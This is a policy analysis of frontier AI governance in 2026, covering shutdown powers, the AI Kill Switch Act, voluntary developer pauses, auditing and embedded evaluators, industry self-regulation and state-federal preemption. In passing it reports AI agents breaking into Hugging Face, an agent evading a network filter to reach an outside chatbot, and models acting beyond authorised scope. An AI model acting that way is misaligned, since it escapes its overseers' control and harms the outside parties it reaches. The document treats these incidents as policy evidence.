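Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposed a new review agency and a narrow emergency power in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The proposal has four levels of response. A narrow jailbreak could require a patch and monitoring. A model that gives moderate help with misuse could stay on sale with narrower access and better logging. If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency would impose temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order and a classified review.

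The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The table compares both designs with the June order.

| Element | June 2026 order | Rasser's proposal | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
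| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A credible, acute threat | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Evidence standard | Unacceptable risk, with no details in the letter | An independently validated finding, with the burden of proof on the government | A finding by the Secretary after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Notice | Calls on the same day, then immediate effect | Written findings | The developer must tell users about the order where practicable |
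| Scope | Both models, for every foreign person | Matched to the severity of the risk | Proportionate to the incident |
| Right of reply | Calls beforehand and a licence application afterwards | The agency would validate the developer's plan for reducing the risk | A petition within 48 hours, while the order stays in force |
| Review | Ordinary litigation | The courts | A federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
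| Restoring access | No criteria or end date | The order lapses if the government misses its deadlines | No terms |

The bill's trigger would probably have excluded the Fable 5 case. A covered incident must involve interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A researcher who persuades a model to write exploit code has not caused any of these. The incident must also happen outside structured testing, so the Hugging Face breach might not qualify either. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model.

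The bill may also leave a gap for new models. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exclude a model released this year, although the Secretary could change the definition by rule. The sponsors could fix the larger problem by allowing an order when there is strong evidence that a covered incident is about to happen.

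The designs also treat government delay in opposite ways. Under the bill, the Secretary has five days to answer a developer's petition, and an unanswered petition counts as refused. Rasser would end the restriction if the agency missed its deadline. His rule gives officials a strong reason to finish their work, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model return just by missing the deadline. CAISI, which he would use as the agency's technical base, had roughly 30 staff. One compromise would allow a single short extension, but only if a court agreed that the danger remained serious.

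Rasser's deadlines would not necessarily have shortened the June suspension. He allows 72 hours for an emergency review and up to 30 days for a full written determination, while the controls lasted 18 days. After the first 72 hours, however, the agency would have had to validate Amazon's claim and choose a proportionate remedy. If Anthropic's description of the jailbreak was accurate, that remedy would have been a patch and monitoring.

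The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for a developer that defies an emergency order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from AI, 25 days at the maximum penalty would equal a year of that revenue. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress arrived in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected bipartisan interest in frontier legislation but thought divided government made its scope and timing uncertain.

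### When developers stop themselves

Some legislators do not want the government to hold this power. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said the companies that own the models should control the kill switch. Developers used their own control several times in 2026.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The company also shelved the October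 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

After its models accessed outside organisations without authorisation, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also planned to work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on a review of the incidents.

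In each case the developer decided what to stop and could also decide when to restart. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume training after the September incident once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the company to judge whether it had met its own condition. An outsider would have needed the developer's cooperation to confirm that the work had stopped, because the developer controlled the computers and the logs. METR's planned review could help explain what went wrong, but reviewing an incident does not in itself give METR a say over the restart.

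Still, these pauses covered training and unreleased models, which the June order could not, and several of the year's incidents began there. The pauses were also narrower, since a developer can stop one kind of training without taking a product away from customers. A developer may also reveal a problem earlier if doing so does not automatically bring a government shutdown.

The main weakness of voluntary pauses is commercial pressure. A developer that pauses alone loses time to its rivals, so it may restart early or describe a minor delay as a major safety measure. Developers could make their pauses more credible by publishing what they have stopped and what must change before they resume. They could also let an outside evaluator check the computing logs and confirm that the conditions were met.

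A kill switch is also useful only if someone notices the problem in time. Bill Gates called one "not enough" and urged the industry to monitor models continuously and automatically.

### When the government wants fewer restrictions

Months before the Fable 5 order, Anthropic had the opposite dispute with the Pentagon. The company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply-chain risk". *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the label to February 2026, and Rasser to March. The label barred the Pentagon and its partners from using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

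The Pentagon could argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may choose what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The supply-chain label went further than buying elsewhere by also pressuring other companies to drop Anthropic.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court and was still fighting it in mid-June. Rozenshtein considered the designation legally dubious, unlike the export controls. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* (2026) said, apparently about this case, that a federal judge had found likely illegal retaliation under the First Amendment. Such a finding is weaker than a final judgment that retaliation occurred.

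The dispute made the June order harder to trust. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Rasser thought an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, although his argument did not depend on it. The government may still have had a sound security concern, but without a written finding checked by an independent body, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment.

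A law that lets officials halt a model can reduce this risk by listing the dangers that justify an order and ruling out a developer's refusal to relax its usage limits as grounds for one. It should also require officials to apply the same test to rival models with similar capabilities, and to explain their reasons to a court if they restrict only one.

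## Handing checks to auditors and industry bodies

Few regulators have the staff to collect all the evidence they want before halting or clearing a model. They can delegate some of this work to private auditors, evaluators who work inside a developer, or an industry-run body. This saves public money but makes regulators depend on private organisations for some of their evidence.

### Which checks to delegate

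Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They concluded that private firms could do much of the auditing under public oversight, including security audits, governance audits (which check whether a company follows its own procedures), and black-box evaluations (in which testers see only a model's answers).

Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies to be directly involved in safety-critical gray-box and white-box evaluations. Gray-box testers get some access to a model's inner workings, while white-box testers get full access, including the weights. They wanted this because a missed danger could do great harm, the tests involve sensitive information, and developers' safety claims are expensive to verify. A jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this work, far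 more than either the AI Office's safety team or CAISI has.

A check is better suited to delegation if the authority could repeat a sample of the work. If an auditor checks that a developer held the safety review its framework requires, an official can later go through the same minutes and emails. It is much harder to repeat weeks of experiments on a model that the developer has since retrained.

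Developers and small non-profits employ many of the people who can do white-box work. An authority can still hire them for one evaluation and have them report to it, as the European Commission may do under its rules on outside experts. The authority then makes the judgement itself.

An auditor also needs a standard to measure against. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, argued in December 2026 that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reason to start with governance audits, because a company's own written procedures already provide a rough standard.

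### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the state House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to none.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. A company that qualifies after that date has 90 days to comply with the audit requirement. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules and the reason for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

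The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, though an auditor without copies will have more trouble defending a finding that the developer later disputes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. DLA Piper (2026) found that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to hold some. Legislators could give both offices an explicit right to read the full report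 on request.

The larger limit is that a company with a weak framework would probably pass the audit if it followed it faithfully. SB 315 therefore delegates the kind of check that Stein and colleagues thought private firms could do, but does not settle who decides whether the framework is good enough.

### California regulates the auditors

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate skilled auditors as independent verification organisations. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

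AB 1405 is closer to a trade register. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. They must also submit their procedures, keep their evidence for ten years and tell clients what they could not examine (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law may not cover tests of a model's dangerous capabilities if those tests do not assess such controls. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

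Anyone who delegates checks has to settle seven questions, and the table compares how the three laws and the embedded evaluators answer them.

| Choice | SB 813 | AB 1405 | SB 315 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accredits | The state, for auditors that apply | The state registers auditors but does not endorse them | Nobody, though the auditor must be competent | Nobody |
| Who pays | The company, at market rates | The company | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator from its own funds |
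| Who selects | The company | The company | The developer | The developer |
| Access | Not specified | Not specified, but the auditor must report gaps | All reasonably necessary materials | By agreement |
| Who gets the report | The state gets a yearly report on methods and funding | The company | The developer, then the state in redacted form | The developer, and usually the public |
| Publication | No duty to publish findings | No duty to publish findings | A summary and a redacted report | By agreement, with redactions |
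| After a false pass | The auditor may lose its designation | Removal from the register and possible referral to the Attorney General | Civil penalties for violations, but no private right to sue under the act | Mostly damage to the evaluator's reputation |

SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version in which a state commission would have published minimum and advanced safety standards. An earlier version might have protected developers from liability if a private body had certified their models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case.

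That seems a better rule than immunity. It still gives developers a reason to buy a good audit and lets victims argue that the auditor missed something. Victims may find it harder to recover money from the auditor, because courts often limit the duties auditors owe to people who never hired them. Legislators who want auditors to be liable for carelessly passing a developer would need to write that into the law, and should probably require insurance, since a small evaluator could not pay the damages from a catastrophe.

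### The auditor's next contract

All three laws let the company choose its auditor. SB 813 and SB 315 both forbid payment that depends on the result, but a company can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year without breaking that rule. Keith reported that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits and are worried about the same conflict of interest.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were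 about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone.

A simple model shows why the problem may be worse in frontier AI. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients that pay it equally. If it fails one, it loses that client. If it passes the client falsely and the state finds out, it loses its licence and all *n* clients. Let *q* be the probability that the state finds out. An auditor that cares only about money will report honestly when:

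*q* × *n* > 1

An auditor with 20 clients will be honest if the state catches more than 5 percent of false passes. But there may be fewer than ten large frontier developers, and an auditor with three clients would be honest only if the state caught more than a third. Fines would lower that figure. If the state assigned the auditors, an auditor would not lose a client by giving it a failing result, and most of the temptation to give false passes would disappear.

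The practical design is a pool of accredited auditors, paid from a fund that developers contribute to. The authority would choose an auditor from the pool for each audit. A developer could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a rival. The pool would be small at first, which would make conflicts of interest harder to avoid.

The shortage of experts also affects the rules on changing jobs. AB 1405 bars people from auditing work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months, and from seeking a job there during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law drops that wait, so auditors can negotiate for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

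### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could learn things a yearly audit misses, because they can follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it. In September 2026, Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, more than 200 researchers argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. SB 315 bars an auditor with a "financial interest" in the developer, which may not cover a partnership like this one. AB 1405 also mentions business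 relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, so it is the better text to copy.

The next dispute was over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that overall description of its talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

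By mid-October Anthropic had given a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One commentator, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, welcomed the step but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

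OpenAI's access was narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described in detail:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. They get unreleased models, copies saved during training, and records of suspicious behaviour.
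- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that its developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It chooses its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

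None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

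The critics are right that this is much less than an employee sees. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. SB 315's auditors will have to check this from 2028, so the two kinds of check could complement each other.

Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing a claim based only on a conversation with an employee, but it can disclose a refusal to confirm. Other agreements could adopt these terms with little change.

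Independent evaluators do publish criticism of developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Even evaluators with a strong record feel pressure when they work by invitation. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they needed six days over three visits and got more complete transcripts only on the last one. Reuters reported that they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A legal right of entry would remove most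 of that worry.

### Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated safety checks for decades. It let Boeing choose employees to certify parts of the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The employees knew the aircraft better than any outsider could, and air travel in the United States had become extremely safe.

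The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the design, but several FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

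The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by the company and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control system, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

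The FAA had delegated so much that it struggled to recognise which decisions it should have kept. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and to check certain assumptions about critical systems before delegating the work. For AI, this suggests that a developer should have to tell the regulator when a model gains a new dangerous capability, even if someone else is doing the testing.

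### Nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but the industry's chief executives hear how their peers are doing, and an insurer that the operators own takes the grades into account.

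The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does, and it keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. In 1987 the NRC shut Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little success. After the shutdown, INPO wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, that the institute's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it.

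Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from several per plant each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Both bodies can also miss a serious fault, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

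### Brokers pay for their own regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Its members fund it, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine a firm or bar a person from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

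FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why the board matters. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police dealers who had kept trading costs high for investors. The dealers had too much influence over the body that was supposed to discipline them. The SEC made the association change how it was run and spend $100 million on better enforcement.

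FINRA handles more routine cases than the SEC could manage alone, but it has also missed large frauds. It received several warnings about Allen Stanford's fraudulent investment business years before the scheme collapsed in 2009. The SEC had warnings too, and a second body does not help much if both fail to act on the same evidence.

| Condition | Aviation before the crashes | Nuclear power | Securities | Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 |
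|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the checkers | The manufacturer | An industry body and its members | An industry body | Firms and non-profits that developers choose |
| Can a company opt out? | No | Not in practice | Not if it deals with the public | Yes, until Illinois's audits begin |
| Regulator behind the checks | Strong powers, too few staff at Boeing | Strong powers, inspectors at every plant | Strong powers over rules and penalties | No national regulator |
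| Competition | Intense, with Airbus | Limited when INPO began | Intense | Intense |
| What the public sees | Little of the delegated work | The regulator's findings, but not INPO's | Most disciplinary decisions | Redacted reports |

All three industries used privately employed checkers, so this does not explain the difference in outcomes. The nuclear regulator had its own people on site, while the FAA relied heavily on what Boeing told it. Nuclear operators also had a strong reason to correct each other. Most were local monopolies that lost little by sharing information, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Frontier developers also worry that one company's failure could turn the public against them all, as the reaction to the 2026 break-ins showed, but they compete much harder and have more secrets to protect.

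### An industry regulator for AI

In October 2026 the White House was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the new Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set one up to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows the securities model well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

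Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and revise its standards faster than Congress can pass a law. It could also let rivals agree on precautions under supervision, which may carry less antitrust risk than agreeing privately. But permission from Clayton would not give it FINRA's powers. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer could leave an AI body and keep selling its models. Members might therefore avoid strict rules because the company that most needs those rules could leave.

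An industry body with real authority would need a statute that requires every large frontier developer to join. A public authority would approve its rules, hear appeals and carry out some inspections itself. Outsiders should hold most of the board seats, and the body should publish its penalties. Congress would also have to limit what the body could do without government review. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because otherwise a private body would be using government power without supervision.

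Developers could set up something closer to INPO without waiting for Congress. It could start by collecting confidential reports of incidents and near misses and warning every member about new kinds of failure, which requires less trust than letting rivals' engineers inspect a training run. But INPO can keep its findings secret because the public can still read the NRC's. If an AI body kept its findings secret without a regulator that publishes its own, the public would know little more than it does now.

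## Dividing authority between national and state governments

A federal statute creating an industry regulator for frontier AI, or any other national regulator, would have to settle what happens to state law. California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to displace state AI laws, and state politicians from both parties have defended those laws.

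### What the Constitution allows each side to do

The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject by saying so in a statute, which is called express preemption. Even without such a clause, courts can find conflict preemption if a company cannot obey a state law without breaking federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Two different deadlines seldom conflict in this sense. If one law requires a report within three days and another within seven, a company that reports on the third day obeys both.

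Congress cannot make state officials run a federal programme. The Supreme Court applied this ban on "commandeering" in *Printz v. United States* (1997), when it struck down a requirement that local sheriffs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it held that Congress also cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. A preemption law therefore has to regulate companies, by giving them duties or a right to be free of additional state duties. The ban would also allow Congress to offer California's Office of Emergency Services copies of federal incident reports, but not to order the office to investigate them.

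Congress can get around that limit by paying states to cooperate. The conditions on a grant must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money and stop short of coercion. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had gone too far when it threatened to take away all of states' Medicaid funding, more than a tenth of a typical state's budget. Federal agencies may impose only those conditions that Congress has authorised.

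State lawmaking is limited even where Congress has passed no law. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and occasionally laws whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs their local benefit. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. SB 53 treats Californian and other developers alike, so a challenge of this kind would probably fail.

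An executive order cannot displace state law by itself because it only instructs federal agencies. An agency can override state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and Congress has given no agency general power over how companies develop AI models. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigns against preemption, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that the president could not block state AI laws through an order alone. The administration seems to accept this, because it used its own order to ask Congress for a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, as Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

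### What the states have enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill in 2024 because he thought it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. A year later, he signed SB 53, a less strict bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, although California opposes similar federal limits on state rules.

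New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version concerned harms to more than 100 people, but later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. When New York's law takes effect in 2027, it will still set a shorter deadline for reporting an incident than California does, 72 hours rather than 15 days. Illinois has added an annual audit.

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would take California further than any other state. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that they would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system if its developer refused to contain it. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would stay in force during court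 review, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

The state would also license independent organisations to monitor large developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The experts who advised on the recommendations included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the regulatory markets proposal. They suggested that officials consider assigning evaluators to developers. Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours and let the state limit the use of AI in designing AI.

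This shutdown power could be used before a disaster, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress requires an incident to have happened already. The power would still be weak against model weights on other people's computers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reported that the recommendations acknowledge this problem. The recommendations would require developers to plan with cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent technical bodies would test those plans.

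A shutdown order would also be easier to challenge than a reporting rule. If California stops a model, customers in Ohio probably lose it too, so a developer could argue that the burden on the rest of the country outweighs the benefit to California. A judge would probably weigh that argument differently in an emergency. The state could also strengthen its case by limiting an order to particular functions where that would be enough.

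None of these recommendations had become law by early December. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had a draft bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has also promised to put shutdown authority into law.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first big federal attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2025 as part of a budget bill. States that enforced such laws would have lost funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Congress also declined to put preemption into that year's defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

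The Senate vote is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than it looks. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules, so a senator could oppose it and still want a national standard. For example, Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the moratorium, drafted a bill in March 2026 that would displace state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

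President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The money comes from a $42.5 billion programme for extending internet access. A state that lost its share could argue that Congress never attached a condition about AI to the money.

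Colorado shows that a federal challenge to a state law may matter even if no court rules on it. The state's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, because Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the state had already delayed it.

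Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent but then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told NPR, for *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), that the letter did not explain what was wrong with the bill. Four months after the letter, he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, and he plans to bring the bill back.

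The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, joined the effort on 1 July 2026 by voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had already replaced its law by then. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and a court can disagree. The FTC's theory also seems to give little basis for preempting SB 53, because making developers disclose their own safety practices is consistent with a federal ban on deception.

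### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general laws, including those on privacy and civil rights.

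In return for this freeze, the draft offered federal rules similar to the state ones. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, undergo an audit every six months and report critical incidents within 15 days. CAISI would have received a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That would be ten times its current budget. But the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with the freeze.

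The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups criticised its preemption clause. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reported that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter against the freeze, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use such a clause in court to attack other state laws. They had reason to worry, because "development" could cover anything a company does to a model before release, including training it to protect children.

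Texas, for example, prohibits developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves. The law is meant to protect users, but its wording regulates development. The law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that a federal law like the one the White House wanted could override parts of the Texas law and leave others in place.

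### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the rules for frontier developers in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July.

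The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write the detailed rules, receive reports and license the independent verifiers. It has three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary and hire an auditor every year. These duties apply to companies that over three years have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
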